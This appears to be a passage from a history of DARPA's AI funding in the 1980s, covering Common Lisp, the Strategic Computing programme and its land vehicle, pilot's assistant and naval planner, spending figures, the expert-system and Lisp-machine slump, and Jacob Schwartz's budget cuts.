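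DARPA had more influence on who took part. The aim was to exchange programs within the agency's research community, and the designers worked over its network, so they did not contact any European group. Europeans later saw this as an unforgivable insult and attacked Common Lisp when the international standards body took up Lisp. The designers also failed to invite IBM's Lisp group, for what Steele and Gabriel call "no good reason".

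The implementers decided almost everything about the language itself, and those from the Lisp machine companies were the hardest to refuse. One member complained that the draft seemed to include as much of Lisp Machine Lisp as its supporters could impose on everyone else. In a 1984 conference speech that Fahlman called traitorous, Gabriel and Rodney Brooks, another designer, criticised their own group for assuming that everyone would have a big Lisp machine. They also thought the group had dismissed too many inefficiencies by saying that a "sufficiently smart compiler" would handle them.

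DARPA's older grants probably affected the design more than anything it did in 1981. The dialect that Symbolics defended came from the MIT laboratory the agency had supported for almost twenty years. Carnegie Mellon's Spice Lisp, also a DARPA project, supplied the first draft of the manual and a working version of the language that anyone could copy for free. Digital, Siemens and Texas Instruments all based their first Common Lisps on that code.

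## The Strategic Computing programme and the AI slump after 1987

In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme to develop computer chips, new kinds of computer and AI software. Unlike ARPA's AI contracts of the 1960s, which rarely specified a user or a deadline, the programme had three military applications with dated targets. About 60 per cent of its money went to industry. The Navy got a useful planning system from it, but DARPA cancelled the best-known project, a self-driving vehicle, in 1988. By then the companies that sold expert systems and Lisp machines were also in trouble, mostly for commercial reasons.

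### Kahn's plan and Cooper's plan

Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computers with many processors and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that together they might produce intelligent machines. The politics favoured him because President Reagan was increasing defence spending and Japan's Fifth Generation programme, a government effort to build computers for AI, had alarmed Congress.

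Kahn wanted to pay for a broad "technology base" and let the uses emerge from it. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, did not think he could sell that to Congress. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper took control of the plan in September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for surgery. He had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just arrived from Xerox, rewrite it around three applications, one for each service:

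- For the Air Force, a "Pilot's Associate" would monitor the aircraft, revise the mission plan and take spoken orders.
- For the Army, an "Autonomous Land Vehicle" would scout ahead without a driver.
- For the Navy, a battle management system would estimate what the enemy had, suggest ways to attack and draft the operation plan.

The plan DARPA published that October also included numerical goals. One was to understand a 10,000-word spoken vocabulary in an office, the same size Roberts had wanted in 1970. The plan contained answers to most of Heilmeier's questions about users, dates and tests.

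But the three applications depended on research that was starting at the same time. Conway's plan did not explain how a new vision program or a faster computer would get from a university into the Army's vehicle, or what the vehicle's engineers should do if either was late. Kahn doubted that anyone could set dates for discoveries.

The terms were very different from those of the 1960s:

| | ARPA's AI contracts in the 1960s | Strategic Computing |
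|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | MIT, Carnegie and Stanford | Industry, with about 60 per cent; 91 institutions in all by 1987 |
| Choice of contractors | Often a direct agreement with the office's director | Mostly open competition |
| What they owed DARPA | Occasional reports | For the applications, demonstrations on fixed dates |
| Intended user | Rarely specified | The Army, Navy or Air Force |

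The new terms partly met the old complaint that ARPA funded a small circle, but many of the newcomers were established defence companies. The National Research Council reports that such companies made up more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI. The older laboratories did not lose funding at first, because the money for Strategic Computing was added to DARPA's existing research budget.

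Competition also slowed the work. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, could no longer agree informally with the researchers on who would do what, because they were now bidding against one another. Most of the vision researchers got their contracts during 1985 and the last three in 1986, but the vehicle that needed their programs had its first demonstration in May 1985.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

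The plan called for a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. It had to drive on and off roads, in changing light and over rough ground, and carry all its computers, according to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). DARPA estimated that vision alone would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second; ordinary computers of the time could execute 30 to 40 million.

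Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who had helped define the applications, asked vision researchers what the vehicle could achieve and by when. He found their answers too cautious and, he said, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected and the two sides compromised, according to a Good Science Project study of the three applications. The Army had no pressing need for a robot vehicle and did not help pay for the early work.

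The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long. It followed a road in four steps:

1. A video camera on top took a colour picture, and a program searched it for the edges of the road.
2. The program calculated points along the middle of the road and placed them on a three-dimensional grid of the ground ahead.
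3. A second program compared this result with earlier ones. If it looked unreliable, the program substituted a path based on stored data.
4. A third program compared the vehicle's position with the path and corrected the steering.

The second step was difficult because a picture does not directly show how far away anything is. One of Maryland's methods assumed that the ground was flat. If a camera 3 metres up sees the edge of the road 10 degrees below the horizontal, that point is 17 metres away on flat ground. But if the road ahead climbs by 5 metres in every 100, the point is only about 13 metres away, and the program places the edge too far away.

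The vehicle met the targets in its main demonstrations:

| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of fairly straight road, using vision for at least 75 per cent of it | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, using vision for 870 metres |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp bend, then turn round and return, using vision throughout | Passed |
| November 1987 | A top speed of 20 km/h and an average of 10 km/h | A top speed of 20 km/h and an average of 14 km/h |

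The first run averaged about 3.5 kilometres an hour, a slow walking pace. In the 1987 demonstration the vehicle also steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 kilometres an hour. That summer, using software from the company Hughes, it had driven across open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. Roland and Shiman call this a first for an autonomous vehicle. But its top speed on a road was only a third of what the plan required across country.

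Vision was the main technical obstacle, as it had been for Shakey. The software behaved differently from day to day as the light changed. It mistook dirt that heavy vehicles had tracked onto the road for the shoulder, and low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac also caused errors. Maryland tried four road-following methods in turn. One sometimes placed the far end of the road underneath the near end. Another, which assumed flat ground, was fast but inaccurate. A third failed on curves, and the fourth was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

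The demonstrations made matters worse, because they came so often that Martin Marietta's engineers used proven equipment and wrote software for the next test. One program for avoiding obstacles worked on the road but not in a car park. University researchers were supposed to try out their ideas on the vehicle, but it was usually in use. They also could not easily send their programs to the company, because it had no ARPANET connection and its computers did not run Unix, the universities' usual operating system.

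The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of researchers and DARPA officials visited the test site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle for experiments, but few researchers wanted to do them. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. One Army officer had complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

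Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built a cheaper vehicle, NavLab, from a Chevrolet van. DARPA funded it partly so that researchers could test risky ideas without an audience, and at first it moved at ten centimetres a second. A successor based on an Army truck, which DARPA funded under a later programme, reached 62 miles an hour on a highway, well above the speed in the 1983 plan, though not off-road. It used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely discounted.

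### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's planner

The Air Force wanted the Pilot's Associate and largely ran the project itself. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies agreed to cover half the costs, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

In a simulated cockpit in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan and advised the pilot how to evade an attack. The computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes. The design combined five expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from specialists), which sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers found a way to infer the pilot's intentions and fit the advice to them. But the system still could not recognise some manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft,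 and it never reached an operational cockpit.

The Navy's project went much better. DARPA set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data as the real command centre. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first expert system, installed in June 1986, tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them to missions. By 1987 the Navy was routinely using it to do in about 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours.

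Researchers at Carnegie Mellon worked on a related system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. They had no security clearance, so they developed it with invented data. The Navy later added the real information, and removed it before sending the system back for more work.

Roland and Shiman conclude from the land vehicle's failure that such projects needed the services' support. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Air Force supported the Pilot's Associate and even put its own engineers in charge. The task probably mattered as much. The Navy's planner worked with reports that people had already put into words and numbers, and its users could wait an hour for an answer. The land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate had to interpret a changing scene and respond at once.

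### Federal spending on AI, 1984–1988

Strategic Computing helped to raise federal spending on AI from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. These are the National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, with the DARPA totals and the other agencies' share worked out from them:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
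| DARPA, applied research | 56 | 78 | 138 | 135.5 | 151 |
| All other agencies | 28 | 45 | 73 | 77.5 | 87 |
| **Total** | **105.6** | **157.1** | **252** | **257** | **274** |
| Total without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |

The totals probably exaggerate spending on AI. In 1986 the difference between the two totals is $116 million, exactly the amount Roland and Shiman give for the whole programme after that year's budget cuts. The larger total therefore seems to include the whole programme, including chips and computer designs that had many other uses. The programme's separate budget for AI research was only about $20 million that year.

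DARPA supplied 73 per cent of the money in 1984 and 68 per cent in 1988, close to the three-quarters that Fleck estimated for the decade after 1964. Applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent of the total, largely because DARPA budgeted Strategic Computing as an applied programme. DARPA's spending on basic research doubled to $44 million in 1987 and then fell by almost a fifth.

Strategic Computing had less money than planned because Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. In 1986 the computing office's part of the programme's budget fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. Funding for AI research fell by less than 10 per cent, but the budget for new computers fell by more than a third, so some applications did not get the fast machines planned for them.

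### Expert systems and Lisp machines

At a meeting in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott asked his audience to imagine that in five years the big strategic programmes and the new companies had failed, and researchers had renamed their projects. *A History of AI*, an unsigned web history, says that something very like this happened in three years.

The companies' main product was the expert system. DENDRAL had led to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed infections. MYCIN's designers kept its medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them. Without the medical rules, that part became a "shell" to which customers could add rules about another subject. Companies sold shells and offered to help write the rules.

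The best-known success was XCON, which John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon developed for Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked out which parts belonged in each order for a VAX computer. An invented rule shows why such a system needed constant attention:

`IF the order has more than four disk drives and one controller, THEN add a controller`

When the manufacturer introduces a controller that can handle eight drives, this rule adds a part the customer does not need. Someone has to find the rule, change it, and check every other rule that depends on the number of controllers. If the product line changes every few months, this work never ends. The system is also useless for any problem the rules do not cover, and it may present a wrong answer as certain. McCarthy called such programs "brittle".

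*A History of AI* reports that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year, but that it eventually needed 59 technical staff and still could not keep up with the company's products. If each employee cost an assumed $100,000 a year, maintenance came to about $6 million a year, far less than the savings. A customer with a similar number of rules but a tenth of the savings would have lost money, so XCON's success was a poor guide to what most buyers could expect.

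Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, which the National Research Council describes as very expensive. General-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, soon undercut them. To compete, a workstation only had to run Lisp well enough, and its buyer could also use it for other work.

The expert-system and Lisp-machine businesses depended on each other. Disappointed buyers of expert systems did not order more Lisp machines. Customers who still wanted an expert system could increasingly run it on cheaper computers, and by 1992 they could choose from 29 shells for IBM-compatible PCs. Symbolics eventually went bankrupt. Other companies in this market sold only software. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) compared the makers of Lisp machines with Gold Hill, which sold AI languages, and with several expert-system companies.

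Expert systems survived the slump, which hurt the companies that had sold them as a general route to machine intelligence much more than it hurt the technique. A 1997 review cited by the Council put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million a year, or about 70 per cent of all commercial AI, with more than 12,000 separate systems in use. Many more worked unnoticed inside other software.

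DARPA had also bet on general-purpose shells and Lisp machines. It paid Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to develop shells that would combine the best methods and serve all its applications, but Roland and Shiman report that neither product became usable in those applications. DARPA bought Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was turning to workstations, and by 1987 even the land vehicle carried a Sun computer.

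### Schwartz's cuts

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He did not think a small agency could create a technology by choosing a goal and struggling towards it, and preferred to wait for a promising trend and then support it. He did not see AI as such a trend, and compared the effort to build it to rowing to the moon. He thought intelligent machines were possible in principle, but that existing methods broke down on larger problems and more money would not fix that.

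Schwartz visited the laboratories and asked them to justify their funding. At Carnegie Mellon, Newell and Reddy led a half-hour presentation on three years of progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz told them he "didn't see any new ideas". But Feigenbaum thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. The part for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. But Schwartz gave more to speech research and NavLab, and started new work on neural networks and machine learning. Much of the money he saved went to computers with many processors.

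These cuts came too late to have started the commercial slump and were too small to explain it. Taking $2.2 million a year from expert systems research could not have ruined an industry whose market was still worth $250 million in the 1990s. Sun would have undercut Symbolics no matter who ran DARPA's computing office. Schwartz was probably not responsible for all of the 1988 fall in basic AI research, because that fiscal year had begun a month before he arrived.

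The cuts mattered far more to universities. Roland and Shiman's figures suggest that Schwartz's office spent about $35 million on basic AI research in 1988 and $21.8 million in 1989. University laboratories could not replace that money by selling software. As DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields had recruited Schwartz and pressed him to cut AI further, but he later restored much of the money for 1991. Robert Simpson, one of the office's AI managers, had persuaded Fields by arguing for AI at every opportunity and compiling a list of more than 80 working or prototype systems.

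DARPA bears more responsibility for the boom than for the crash. The National Research Council says that Strategic Computing attracted a great deal of venture capital and that the market for Lisp machines was clearly tied to it. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh describes the 1980s as a "government-funded AI bubble" and accepts that a real AI winter followed, although he rejects the idea of one in the 1970s. However, many investors were private, and DARPA did not make companies buy software that they could not maintain.

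DARPA never announced that Strategic Computing had failed. It drafted a plan for a second phase in 1989 but did not release it, and moved its effort to "high performance computing", the use of very fast machines for problems such as forecasting the weather. According to its own accounts, DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the programme by 1993. Congress did not ask for a review of what the money had achieved.

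### Did DART repay the investment?

Defenders of DARPA's AI spending often cite DART, a program that helped the military plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman write that it "is said to have contributed enough" to the war to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. A broader version of the claim is that DART repaid all the money DARPA had ever put into AI.

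Roland and Shiman give no figures for the savings and do not say who calculated them. It is also unclear how much DART would have had to save to repay the investment. Strategic Computing's AI research cost about $20 million a year in the mid-1980s, which would come to some $200 million over the decade. The Council's broader figures for DARPA total $735 million for 1984 to 1988 alone, more than three times as much.

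A proper test would compare the movements that planners arranged with DART to those they could have arranged without it, and put a price on the difference. Some of the benefit was probably time saved, which is valuable in a war but hard to convert into dollars. It is plausible that DART was useful, and the Navy's planner, which did similar work, cut the time for one set of tasks to a tenth. But the claim about DART's financial return is unproven, and one profitable program would not show that the land vehicle or the general-purpose shells had been worth their cost.

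### From one patron to many

DARPA's position weakened in the 1990s. Its budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, although it spent more on applied work. Meanwhile, companies were putting AI into their own products. AI-related patents awarded in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, and private firms held the vast majority. IBM, which had largely abandoned AI around 1960, held the most. Technology companies and their investors now pay for the largest AI systems, public agencies mostly support smaller university projects, and no single government office has as much influence over the field as ARPA's office had in the 1960s.
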